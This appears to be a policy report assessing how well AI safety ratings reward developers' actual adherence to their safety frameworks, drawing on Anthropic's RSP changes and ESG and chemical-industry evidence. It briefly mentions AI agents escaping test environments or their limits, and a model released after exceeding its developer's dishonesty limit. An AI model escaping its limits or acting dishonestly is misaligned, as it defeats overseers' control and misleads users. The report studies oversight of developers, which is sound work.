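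Two of the eight reviewers also left and one joined, and not every reviewer grades every domain. Reviewers may also expect more testing as models become more dangerous. Not all the improvements on frameworks come from better drafting, because Alibaba Cloud still has no framework. The table shows the order of events, but it can't show that ratings caused any of these changes.

The Future of Life Institute's comments are more specific on human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. In December 2025, the institute criticised Anthropic for leaving such a trial out of its latest round of risk assessment. By July 2026, according to the institute, no company had run one on the flagship model being graded. Anthropic says that laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Still, a published criticism and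 an indicator devoted to these trials had not led companies to run them on the graded models by July.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's old policy implied that the company would stop developing or deploying a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. According to GovAI, this promise always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was firm.

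Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, removes the language about pausing and divides the safeguards into two groups. Anthropic promises the first group whatever its competitors do, including the ASL-3 protections it already had. It now only recommends the second group to the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves.

Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. This made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had called its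 own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who also cited competition, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic says that it could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. A company writing mainly for graders would have been tempted to do that, because a promise to pause can score well with SaferAI even if the company sets its requirements too low for the promise ever to matter. Anthropic instead gave up a clause that raters reward and accepted the bad publicity. Its explanation may be self-serving, but its grade was evidently not its first concern.

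The publicity was bad partly because the old text had been so definite. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped giving any weight to AI companies' safety promises.

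Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replies that he always expected the policy to change and that a voluntary pause was never one of its main goals. He objects to treating every loosening as dishonourable because this makes companies afraid to admit mistakes. He says that if he had expected this reaction, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in the first place. Other companies may also choose weak policies from the start if critics punish a company more for withdrawing a strong promise than for never making one.

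GovAI's analysts disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain commitments it won't follow. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so losing the promise to do so worried them less. If they were right, any rater who gave the old clause full credit was rewarding a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

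They also valued the requirements Anthropic added. The company must now publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. Outsiders can check whether the reports appear on time, but the contents are still mostly self-reported because the policy requires independent review only in limited circumstances.

FLI's graders urged Anthropic to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments, but they raised its framework grade from C+ to B-. They judged the framework the most detailed of those they graded, with definitions, thresholds and threat models, and credited its provisions for outside review of the risk reports and of whether the company follows its procedures. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May 2026, according to its list of versions, so the graders may have judged later versions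 as well as the February text.

Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise and got a better grade for the document that had contained it. The graders may have valued the new reporting more than a promise they had never fully believed, or the new panel may have been more generous.

### Why precise promises are expensive

Raters reward precise promises, but precise promises also give regulators and opposing lawyers something to use. Suppose Alder thinks it has a one in five chance of missing its target of 200 hours of testing. If it misses, there is an even chance that the state will find out and impose a fine of $1 million, the maximum in California. The expected fine is:

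0.2 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

If Alder promised only "appropriate" testing, the expected fine would be close to zero, because the state would struggle to prove a breach. A large developer can easily afford a $100,000 fine, so private lawsuits and bad publicity probably matter more to it, but these also give it a reason to use vague wording. A company's lawyers are therefore likely to advise against the specific promises that its raters encourage.

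The law also requires companies to cover certain subjects, which makes frameworks longer. FLI found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions. If the law requires a company to address a subject and then penalises it for failing to do what it wrote, one would expect longer documents with few exact promises.

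Fear of a fine is a plausible but unproven explanation. xAI softened its wording in August 2025, months before California's law took effect, so a fine could have influenced xAI only if it was anticipating the law. Competition is another possible cause. Google DeepMind's revised framework lets the company justify releasing a model partly by how little risk the model adds to what competitors have already created. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible.

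Clauses like these protect a careful company from falling behind a careless one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards. But if every company measures itself against the others, each one that lowers its standards makes it easier for the rest to do the same. A slightly better grade gives a company little reason to resist that pressure.

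### G42 and the advice it took

G42 is the best example of a company that produced a good framework with a rater's help. When it announced the framework in February 2025, G42 (2025) said that SaferAI and METR had helped shape its strategies for governance and reducing risk.

The framework, which SaferAI later ranked third, scores highest in one of the areas where G42 says it had help. It beats the median by one percentage point each on risk identification and risk analysis, three on risk treatment, and 18 on governance. Each part counts for a quarter of the total, so governance accounts for 4.5 of the nearly six points that separate G42 from the median company. G42 got 90% for a management committee on risk, where ten other companies got nothing. It also got 90%, the highest mark, for promising annual external audits.

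A risk committee may be a good thing to have, and taking advice from specialists is a sensible way to set one up. A sceptic would say that SaferAI taught G42 how to pass SaferAI's test, but the advice would be a problem only if G42 adopted the wording without doing the work it describes.

G42 seems to have taken some action on its framework. In the announcement, it named the four members of the new committee, including its general counsel and its head of technology risk. It also promised a transparency report, and published the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that October. Outsiders can check the appointments and the report, but neither shows whether the committee would stop a profitable release.

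The case also doesn't show that ratings made G42 improve. SaferAI gave its advice while G42 was writing the framework, and scored the result afterwards. G42 had already promised at Seoul to publish a framework, so it had a reason to look for help even if nobody graded the result. The case does suggest that a rater's advice can improve a document, although SaferAI isn't an independent judge of that improvement.

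### What the ratings themselves changed

FLI's survey is the clearest example of a rating causing companies to do something, because the survey would not exist without the index. Participation was poor at first, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies had little or no interest then. He said the current response from more than half of them "shows that they care".

However, the number of companies answering has stopped growing. Five of the eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai) answered for the winter 2025 edition. Cumming said five companies were taking part "for the first time", which must refer to the total, since xAI had answered before. In 2026 the total was still five, because Meta answered and xAI didn't, but FLI had added a ninth company, Mistral, so the share fell from 63% to 56%.

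The index counts survey participation as one of ten indicators for information sharing. In the winter edition, FLI advised Meta to complete the survey. Meta did, and its information-sharing grade rose from D- to D+, while xAI's fell from C to D. Other indicators could have contributed to both changes. Still, Meta's compliance with a specific recommendation is better evidence of the index's influence than a general improvement in grades would be, though answering survey questions is closer to writing than to making models safer.

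The survey also covers whistleblowing, a more important subject. In December 2025, FLI credited Anthropic with sharing more details of its whistleblowing policy and promising to publish it soon. Anthropic had published it by July 2026. The survey may have sped up publication, or Anthropic may have been planning to publish anyway.

Better policies haven't always come with better treatment of employees. FLI's reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. Even the companies with the best policies scored at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check that the system works.

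Tegmark also says that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". If so, it may be changing what companies do in ways that don't appear in published documents. But he leads the organisation that runs the survey, and he gave no example. Meeting minutes showing that a company adopted a safeguard after discussing its grade would be much stronger evidence. Without access to internal records, researchers could test whether companies improve faster on practices that raters grade than on similar practices that nobody grades.

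Mistral is new to the index and came last, with an F. So far it has disputed the method, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. If Mistral does publish a framework, it will be hard to tell whether the F prompted it, because its Seoul pledge and European law are also possible reasons.

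## What happened when other industries were graded on policies and disclosures?

In the early 1990s, rating agencies began to grade large companies on their social and environmental behaviour, and investors now call these grades ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings. American law makes many factories report the toxic chemicals they release, so researchers can compare some ESG ratings with a measure of conduct. Nobody can yet do this for AI safety ratings. Chemical companies, regulators and the British military have also relied on written commitments to prevent harm, and in several cases somebody later examined what the commitments achieved.

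### Decoupling

Sociologists call the separation of an organisation's formal policy from its daily practice "decoupling". Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, programmes and written rules because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. These structures bring legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work, and they sometimes get in its way. A bus company, for example, must serve its required routes even when hardly anyone rides. Managers therefore keep the official structure for outsiders, let staff do the work as circumstances demand, and discourage inspections that would reveal the difference.

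Meyer and Rowan observed that accrediting agencies, trustees and governments tend to accept credentials and vague goals at face value. They also thought that organisations in the same industry come to look alike on paper while their practices vary widely. If AI developers behave the same way, differences between their frameworks are a poor guide to differences in how they work.

Meyer and Rowan's theory, which they didn't test on data, predicts that decoupling should be worst where outsiders can't judge an organisation's results, as with schools or research laboratories. Outsiders then judge the organisation by whether it has the right structures. Paperwork matters little where buyers can easily judge a product, because they discipline its maker. AI developers are in both positions. A customer soon notices if a model writes bad code, but can't tell whether the company's precautions would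 prevent a catastrophe.

Decoupling policy from practice isn't always dishonest. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Anthropic's staff, who disagreed about what their own policy required for information security, seem to have been muddling through. Outsiders who find a breach usually can't tell whether it was deliberate.

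*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argued that growing demands for accountability push organisations to follow their own policies. But it also described a second gap, between means and ends, in which an organisation does what its policy requires and the policy does little to achieve its purpose. In the terms used for AI frameworks, the older gap, between policy and practice, is a failure of adherence, and the second is close to a failure of adequacy. Alder, the invented developer, could give its specialists all 200 hours but let them try only well-known attacks, and an auditor who checked the hours would find nothing wrong.

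### Did good scores go with less pollution?

KLD Research & Analytics was one of the first ESG rating agencies, and by the mid-2000s funds worth more than $10 billion followed its ratings. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) compared those ratings with government records. The *Journal of Economics and Management Strategy* published the final version in 2009.

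KLD gave each company a yes or no on seven environmental strengths, such as a notably strong programme for preventing pollution, and seven concerns, such as substantial fines or large emissions. Chatterji and colleagues looked up the toxic emissions, fines, major spills and refused permits of 588 companies that KLD had rated between 1991 and 2003. The table shows the change in each outcome associated with one extra concern, for companies of similar size in the same industry. The last column also accounts for the company's earlier record on that outcome.

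| Outcome | One extra concern | One extra concern, allowing for past record |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | Nearly tripled | 33% higher |
| Value of fines | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Number of fines a year (average 1.06) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill (average 14.0%) | 16.6% | 16.1% |

Companies with more strengths did not later emit significantly less or pay significantly lower fines, and they also tended to have more concerns. Even the strength for preventing pollution had no statistically significant link with later emissions, fines or spills. The strength for clean plant and equipment was slightly more predictive, because companies that had it were less likely to report major spills.

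KLD also overlooked many of the worst polluters. It assigned a concern for substantial emissions to only 53% of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to sales. It flagged 81% of the biggest polluters in absolute terms.

An investor trying to predict a company's emissions would have done better to look at its past emissions than at its KLD marks. Past emissions, together with company size, industry and year, explained 83.1% of the variation in emissions. Adding all 14 KLD marks raised this to 83.2%. Without past emissions, the marks explained only 74.5%.

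The study compared KLD's ratings of companies' strengths only with harms, so KLD may have been right to reward a company for something else, such as a useful green product. It also covered only American facilities, so a company that moved its dirtiest work abroad would look cleaner than it was.

The concerns KLD records about companies resemble the Midas Project's list of lapses, because both mostly cover what a company has done. The strengths KLD records are more like the credit SaferAI gives for describing good processes. On this evidence, a rater should expect to learn more from a company's failures than from its programmes.

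### Large companies and their data

A company may also get a good score because it employs more people to supply the rater with data. *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score* (Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel, 2019) tested this using ratings and 157 indicators from ASSET4, a Thomson Reuters database. Larger companies scored higher, as did companies with more resources for providing ESG data and companies with more data available. *Evaluating ESG performance* (2024) found the same link with size among 4,525 American companies.

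These correlations could have an innocent explanation. A large company can afford better pollution controls as well as a bigger reporting department, so its score may be higher because it behaves better. Drempetic and colleagues suspect instead that the scoring method favours large companies. To find out, researchers would have to compare large and small companies that behave equally well, using a measure of behaviour that doesn't come from the companies' reporting departments.

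The same doubt applies to the high scores of the largest AI developers on the White House commitments.

### Do companies improve after a bad rating?

The best evidence in favour of ratings also comes from KLD. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) predicted that companies would improve most after a poor rating, especially if they could improve cheaply or had more to gain. The study followed several hundred companies and used KLD's decision to start rating many companies it had not rated before. Those companies had not asked for a rating, so the study could compare their behaviour before and after they were rated.

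Companies with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none, according to a summary in Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*. The makers of AI safety ratings hope for this kind of change in conduct.

Some of the improvement may not be due to the ratings, because dirty companies tend to improve anyway. A factory that has an accidental release one year will usually have a cleaner year next, and a company that has never tried to cut its emissions can start with the easy reductions. The expansion of KLD's coverage helps separate the effect of the rating from this tendency, but the companies with poor ratings were still different from the others to begin with.

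Sharkey and Bromley (2015) found that rated companies cut their emissions further as KLD rated more of their peers. In highly regulated industries, even unrated companies cut theirs when KLD rated their peers, perhaps because their managers expected KLD to rate them soon. Raters of AI developers already cover most of the main competitors, so they may benefit from the first effect. The second might matter for smaller developers that no index includes yet.

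Favorable ratings can reduce the behavior they reward. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos's study of KLD's early ratings for charitable giving. KLD called a company generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pre-tax profits to charity, and hoped that other companies would give more to earn the label. Companies without the label did not respond, and those with it cut their giving by about a quarter, from more than 2% of profits to about 1.5%.

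Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers didn't want shareholders to think they were giving away too much money, and disliked the extra scrutiny that came with praise. Financial analysts did later penalise companies with favourable ratings. The gap between generous and less generous companies had been stable for years before KLD arrived, so the generous ones probably weren't just returning to normal after an unusual year. However, this finding covers only one kind of behaviour, at a time when shareholders' interests dominated business thinking. It isn't clear that investors would punish an AI company for a good safety grade, though they might if they thought safety work was delaying its products.

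KLD's environmental ratings had an advantage over framework ratings. To get a concern for substantial emissions removed from its KLD rating, a company had to emit less or file a false report with the government. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the measured task was nearly the same as the important one.

### The chemical industry's velvet glove

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it.

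The codes required companies to have programmes and specialist staff, but each company set its own targets. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association didn't require outside checks, and in the programme's first decade it expelled nobody for failing to follow the codes.

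King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They collected emissions reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more damage than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

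Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions then fell by nearly half over the ten years. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members' improvement sped up. In King and Lenox's main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members.

This doesn't prove that Responsible Care made its members worse. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, the difference was no longer statistically significant, although that test relied on only the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others and so looked dirtier than they were. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' progress. They suggest it may have helped indirectly, by drawing campaigners' attention to companies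 that had not joined.

They attribute the failure to membership making good and bad companies look alike. A heavy polluter could join, point to the codes if anything went wrong, and count on outsiders being unable to tell how much work it had done. The Seoul commitments have much the same structure, since each company chose its own thresholds and there are no outside checks or penalties.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body for American nuclear plants. According to the political scientist Joseph Rees, the institute was very successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It dealt with a few companies that faced little competition because the government regulated their business closely. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice showed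 the commission its private assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered the plant to shut down.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate each company and impose penalties. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program later added mandatory compliance and auditing, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, so King and Lenox's results apply to the program's early years.

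### When self-policing was more than symbolic

In the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency began offering lower penalties to companies that looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. A company that accepted was making a promise about its future conduct, much as an AI developer does when it publishes a framework.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined which American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

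One possible explanation for the surprising finding about threats is that companies under threat want only to make the threat go away, while those that volunteer do so because their managers believe in the rules. *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's short article about the research, gives more weight to regulators' monitoring than to their threats. Short told Ruvinsky that activists can monitor companies too. But the article also quotes an expert who points to plenty of evidence that large penalties improve compliance, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

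*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that facilities that committed to police themselves had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic chemicals. It found strong evidence of this improvement among facilities with clean past records and none among the others. Toxic releases are a better measure of improvement than recorded violations because they depend less on how often inspectors visit, and regulators inspected self-policing facilities less often.

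A weakness of both studies is that facilities chose whether to take part, so those with clean records that volunteered may have been about to improve anyway. The result is still useful to a rater, because a promise combined with a clean record identifies companies that are likely to do better, even if the promise didn't cause the improvement.

AI developers get less in return for admitting problems than companies did under the environmental regulators, who rewarded disclosure with lower penalties and fewer inspections. California's attorney general cited one of OpenAI's disclosures in the state's lawsuit against the company. The state may have been right to do so, but it could make other developers less willing to disclose problems.

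### Audits and safety cases that stayed on paper

Inspection doesn't help much if the inspectors look mainly at documents. The safety researchers Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae studied the corrective actions that followed safety audits and found that most of them concerned paperwork. An auditor who finds an out-of-date procedure can ask the company to update it and confirm that it did. Checking whether workers follow the procedure, or whether it would protect them if they did, takes longer and leads to more arguments. Better paperwork may still make work safer, so we can't tell from the number of corrective actions how many accidents the audits prevented.

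On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all fourteen people on board died. The year before, its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed the aircraft's safety case, the same kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind promises in its framework.

The Nimrod Review, published by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. But the people who prepared the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than thirty years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. BAE Systems left many hazards unresolved, and the Ministry of Defence accepted the result after QinetiQ, an independent adviser, supported it.

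One case can't show how often safety cases fail, and Haddon-Cave knew the outcome when he judged the people involved. But the Nimrod's safety case included a detailed hazard analysis and a role for an independent adviser, and anyone who graded it on features like these in 2005 would probably have graded it well.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers?

The clearest improvements in these cases came where outsiders could measure the result. AI developers have no equivalent of the government's emissions inventory. No outsider regularly publishes figures on how often agents escape their limits inside a company, or how long its testers had with each model.

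Close surveillance of the whole industry is also mostly missing, but the White House has told developers to hire external auditors, who could become the informed outsiders that Responsible Care lacked. The Nimrod case suggests that their usefulness will depend on what they examine.

California law provides for fines, but they are small for a large developer, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI could lead to a stronger sanction, but the case is undecided.

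There are few AI developers, so inspectors could give each one a lot of attention. Rees thought that having few companies was part of the reason nuclear self-regulation worked. But the nuclear plants that cooperated so well were hardly competing with each other, while AI developers are competing intensely.

AI ratings are hard to test because they cover so few companies. Chatterji and colleagues had 3,831 annual company records. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, so at one record per company per year, it would need more than 400 years to collect as many.

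The most serious outcomes are too rare to be a good test of ratings. In 98% of the annual records, a company had no refused permits and no forced shutdowns of offshore platforms, and Chatterji and colleagues found no link between KLD's overall scores and these rare events. The catastrophes that safety frameworks address are much rarer, and too harmful to wait for as a test of the ratings. A rating of AI developers can therefore be tested only against lesser events, such as missed deadlines, skipped tests and agents that escaped a test environment. A company could do well on all of these and still be unprepared for a catastrophe, as the Nimrod's thirty years of service suggest.

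In the KLD data, a company's past emissions predicted its later emissions better than the agency's ratings did, and among the self-policing facilities, those with clean records were the ones that improved. This link between past and later performance applies to AI developers even without an emissions inventory or a regulator, but their records are short and depend heavily on what each company discloses. The factories in these studies had to report their emissions, so their records were much easier to compare.

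## How could a rating give adherence more weight than stated policy?

A rater that wants to reward good conduct can grade it separately from the written framework, give it more weight, or deduct points when a company breaks a commitment. Several raters already do some of this. All three methods require evidence of whether companies follow their frameworks, and most of the available evidence is text that the companies wrote.

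### A rubric with a grade for adherence

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria in three categories.

| Category | Question | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
| Adherence | Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment |
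| Assurance | Can outsiders be confident of both? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" uses "effectiveness" to mean adequacy. It divides its seven criteria into 21 indicators, nine of which measure adherence through feasibility, compliance and empowerment. To judge feasibility, a grader considers how difficult the commitments are and whether the company has the skills and resources to meet them. Compliance depends on whether someone is clearly responsible for the framework, whether staff have a reason to follow it, whether the company monitors them, and whether separate people oversee the work. Empowerment depends on whether the staff who implement the framework have enough time, money and information, and whether the product team can interfere with them.

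These are reasons to expect a company to follow its framework, but they don't show that it has. None of the nine indicators covers whether the company kept its earlier commitments, and a track record comes up only as a sign of competence. This is a serious omission, because factories' past emissions predicted their later emissions better than KLD's ratings did. However, only four companies had published frameworks when Alaga and colleagues wrote, so there was little record to grade.

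An outside grader would also have to judge most of the nine indicators from documents. Alder, the invented developer, would score well on responsibility because it names a chief risk officer who signs every release decision. The grader wouldn't know that Alder had cut its 200 hours of testing to a weekend.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. A rater could survey independent experts, preferably more than 20, or run a Delphi study, in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and grade again. A rater could also conduct an audit with access to confidential information, which they consider particularly useful for grading credibility and all three adherence criteria. Without that access, twenty experts who had read Alder's framework could largely agree on how well Alder followed it and still be wrong.

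### Multiplying instead of averaging

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. A framework with an F on both effectiveness criteria and an A on the other five would not deserve praise, but its average would fall between a B and a C. They expect readers to average the grades anyway, so they suggest in a footnote that a rater could multiply the three categories:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

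Suppose that Company A has an excellent framework and mostly ignores it, while Company B has a mediocre framework and mostly follows it.

| | Effectiveness | Adherence | Assurance | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Company B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.23 |

A has the higher average because its good marks for text make up for its poor adherence, but B has the higher product because a single very low mark greatly reduces a product.

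If a rater doubles the weight on adherence, both products double, to 0.30 for A and 0.47 for B, so the ranking doesn't change. To make adherence count for more, the rater has to raise it to a power. Squaring it gives A 0.03 and B 0.15, so B's score goes from about one and a half times A's to five times.

An ordinary weighted average can also put B first. If adherence counts for half the total and the other two categories for a quarter each, A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.63. B leads when adherence counts for more than about 38% of the total, slightly above the third it has in a simple average.

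Both methods give more influence to adherence, the score outsiders know least about. If the grader had put A's adherence at 0.31 instead of 0.20, A would have won on the product too. A grader working from documents could easily make an error of that size. Multiplication also heavily penalizes secretive companies. Birch, the invented developer with good habits and two pages of generalities, would score close to zero for assurance and therefore close to zero overall.

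### Separate grades

A rater can publish separate grades for policy and adherence instead of choosing a formula to combine them. The Open Government Partnership, an international body to which governments make pledges about openness, grades the design of each pledge separately from its results. Its *Analyze Data to Resolve Urban Problems in Seoul Through Cooperative Governance* covers a pledge in Seoul's 2017 action plan that was specific enough to verify but had low ambition and marginal early results. *Strengthen the Accountability of the Seoul Metropolitan Government by Sharing Public Information* covers another pledge from the same plan, which was not verifiable but had high ambition and major early results.

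Two pledges are too few to tell which features of a pledge lead to results. But a rater who graded only how checkable each pledge was would have given the higher grade to the one that achieved less. Readers can see this because the partnership reports checkability and results separately.

Wang and colleagues similarly separated joining a forum from sharing information when they scored the White House commitments on information sharing. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers didn't assume that consortium members shared information with each other. Only seven companies got the point for a forum that shares information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

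The Midas Project (2025) described its tracker of the Seoul commitments as an evaluation of follow-through, although a company could fulfil most of the commitments by writing documents. It gave no company more than a B-, gave six companies an F, and found that ten of the sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every commitment.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) goes further. It limits its risk assessment domain to assessments that companies have carried out, and says its current harms domain covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". A reader who cares mainly about conduct could average these two domains and ignore the other four. Converting the letter grades back into numbers gives:

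| Company | Risk assessment and current harms | All six domains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.50 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.15 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.15 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Apart from some ties, the companies' order doesn't change. Perhaps the companies that write better policies also behave better. But the risk assessment domain is based on self-reported practice, so a company that documents its work well would score well in both columns even if its conduct were ordinary.

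A separate grade for following the framework would be harder to produce, because for most companies the rater would have no evidence to base it on. FLI's reviewers had this problem with whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies.

One solution is to publish a range. Mushkani (2026) does this in *Measuring What Matters*, for an index of how far the people affected by AI can influence the organisations that produce it. The low end counts every unknown indicator as zero, and the high end counts it as full marks. The average of the indicators with evidence falls between the two.

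In the pilot, OpenAI scored 0.32 on the known indicators, which were about 40% of the total, and Anthropic scored 0.20 on about 28%. If the unknown indicators were spread evenly across the index's four categories, OpenAI's full score could be as low as 0.32 × 0.40, or about 0.13. With full marks on the unknown 60%, it would be 0.73. Anthropic's full score could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.78, a range that contains all of OpenAI's. A reader who saw only the two pilot scores would think OpenAI was clearly ahead.

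Ranges for adherence to safety frameworks would probably be at least as wide. Readers who want a ranking would dislike them, but they would represent the uncertainty better than a precise grade. Mushkani recommends that buyers use the low end, which gives companies a reason to publish evidence. Using the low end would also put Birch near the bottom again.

### Discounting what nobody has checked

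A rater could also give less credit for a claim until someone outside the company confirms it. In Mushkani's index, a company gets partial credit for declaring that it meets an accessibility standard and full credit if an independent party has verified this.

If SaferAI capped every unverified mark at 50%, little would change, because most marks are already lower than that. Amazon would lose some of its 74% for describing its security, and G42 would lose some of its 90% for promising external audits. Halving every unverified mark would affect every company. If nothing had been verified, Anthropic would fall from 34% to 17%, OpenAI to 16.5% and Google DeepMind to 10%, but the ranking would stay the same.

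The discount would matter once a company let someone check its claims. If an auditor confirmed everything in Google DeepMind's framework, the company would keep its 20% and overtake Anthropic. That would give every other company a reason to hire an auditor, but the ranking might not be fair. Halving unverified marks amounts to assuming that about half of the claims behind them are false, and nobody knows the true proportion. If nearly all of Anthropic's claims were true, the rater would have ranked a less thorough framework above Anthropic's only because someone had checked it.

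A more elaborate version weights each indicator by the strength of its evidence. For example, FLI could ignore its division into domains and give indicators of stated policy a weight of 1, self-reported practice 2 and outside observation 4.

| Kind of evidence | Indicators | Share with equal weights | Share with weights of 1, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated policy | 13 | 35% | 16% |
| Self-reported practice | 14 | 38% | 35% |
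| Outside observation | 10 | 27% | 49% |

Giving more weight to indicators with stronger evidence would make FLI's index much less dependent on companies' promises. Outsiders can confirm facts such as lobbying, military contracts and whether a company answered FLI's survey, but these don't show whether it ran the tests in its framework. A rater who uses this weighting may therefore end up grading what is easiest to observe instead of whether companies follow their frameworks.

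It would be better to compare the strength of evidence about the same commitment. Even then, averaging can produce an absurd result. Suppose Alder promises 200 hours of testing, its system card reports 200 hours, and an auditor finds that the specialists had only a weekend. With the same weights, Alder gets full marks for the promise and the card and nothing for the audit:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 4 × 0) ÷ 7 = 0.43

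Alder would get 43% on a commitment that it broke and then misreported. The auditor's finding should replace the company's account rather than be averaged with it.

### Taking points off for breaches

A rater could also subtract points for every breach. If each breach lost a company five points, xAI's score from SaferAI would fall from 16% to 11% because it released Grok Code Fast 1 when the model exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty.

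OpenAI's score would depend on how the rater handled the accusations over GPT-5.3-Codex and the three releases without risk tiers. The table covers the case where only OpenAI and xAI lose points.

| How the rater counts the accusations | OpenAI's score | Rank among twelve |
|---|---|---|
| No deduction while OpenAI disputes them | 33% | 2nd |
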